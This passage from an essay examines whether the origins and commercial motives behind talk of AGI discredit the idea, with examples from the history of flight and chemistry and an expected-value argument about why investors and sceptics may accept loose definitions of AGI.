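The argument from archetypes also competes with the argument from interests. *Seeking Reason and Rebirth* makes this point about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. Someone who looks for an unconscious pattern behind it may overlook conscious motives, such as wealthy investors' hope of profit. Likewise, if Huang announces AGI to sell chips, that motive explains the announcement without an archetype such as the golem.

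### Judging an idea by its origin

All these arguments can lead us to conclude that an idea has no merit because of where it came from or what people use it for. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring shape of the benzene molecule after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, an ancient symbol that Jungians regard as an archetype. But X-ray measurements later confirmed that the molecule is a ring.

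People told myths about flight, such as the Greek story of Icarus, long before anyone built a flying machine. *Seeking Reason and Rebirth* quotes three examples that the twelfth-century philosopher Moses Maimonides gave of impossible things the imagination can produce: an iron ship that floats in the air, a man whose head reaches heaven while his feet rest on the earth, and an animal with a thousand eyes. We now have flying metal ships, but no man of that height. Maimonides had good reason to think that all three were imaginary, but he could not have worked out from that which of them engineers would one day build.

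Flight also shows how a mythical goal can become testable. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew for 12 seconds on its first attempt and 59 seconds on its longest. Some people still credit Alberto Santos-Dumont with the first aeroplane flight, which he made in Paris in 1906, partly because his machine took off on its own wheels while the Wrights had used a launching rail. This argument about what should count as the first flight closely resembles the one about harnesses, and it hasn't led anyone to doubt that aeroplanes exist.

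The comparison with flight doesn't make AGI any more likely. The elixir of eternal life was also a myth, and chemists have not produced it. Birds at least showed that something heavier than air could fly, just as people show that a physical system can have general intelligence. But an engineer can't tell from a bird how to build a wing that will carry a person, or how long the work will take.

The origin of a belief does matter when it is our only reason to hold the belief. If a salesman says a used car is reliable and we then learn that he earns a commission, we should give his word less weight, but we haven't learned that the car is unreliable. The sensible next step is to have a mechanic look at it. Hanna and Bender are right that AI companies gain from talk of AGI, so we should give less weight to what Huang and Brockman say about it. We have much less reason to discount test scores when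 someone outside the companies designed and ran the test.

One version of their argument avoids the fallacy. Words get their meaning from how people use them, so if people used "AGI" only to inspire awe and never to sort machines into those that have it and those that don't, the word would be empty. "Feel the AGI!" is one such use. But Hendrycks and colleagues use the same word to give one machine 27 points and another 57. So only some uses of the word are empty, and we have to ask what each speaker means by it.

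### Why people accept weak criteria

The defensible claim in these arguments is that people may find the story of AGI so attractive, or so frightening, that they accept definitions and tests for it that they would reject for anything else.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an investor believes that AGI would be worth $10 trillion to her company, and that the company has a 1% chance of building it. The expected value is

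$$0.01 \times \$10\ \text{trillion} = \$100\ \text{billion}$$

Now suppose a stricter definition would halve the chance. The expected value would still be $50 billion, far more than she plans to invest, so she has little reason to spend a month arguing about definitions. Her reasoning is sound if the $10 trillion figure is right, but she took that figure from the story, and nobody can check it. A person who fears extinction can reason the same way, with an enormous loss in place of the profit.

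The behaviour of large companies fits this explanation fairly well. Zuckerberg made AGI a goal for Meta while admitting that he had no short definition of it. Microsoft committed billions of dollars under an agreement that let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been achieved. By contrast, a company ordering a data centre would normally have engineers check the power supply before it paid the final bill.

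There are other possible explanations. Microsoft was also buying the right to sell OpenAI's current software, which was valuable under any definition of AGI. New fields often begin with loose terms, and nineteenth-century biologists made progress on heredity long before they could say what a gene was. An experimenter could test whether the story itself lowers people's standards by giving investors the same proposal with the same vague milestones, calling the goal "AGI" in half the copies and "advanced office software" in the rest, and counting how many in each group ask for a clearer test. Both groups would have to see the same expected profits, or the experiment would only show that people care less about details when more money is at stake.

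If the explanation is right, it also applies to sceptics. Someone who finds the idea of a thinking machine repellent may accept a weak reason for denying that a machine thinks, such as a single silly mistake, even though she would never judge a person that way.

The effect also seems to weaken when a loose definition would cost somebody money. Under Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. Marcus and Brundage, who could each lose their bet, agreed on its terms in advance.
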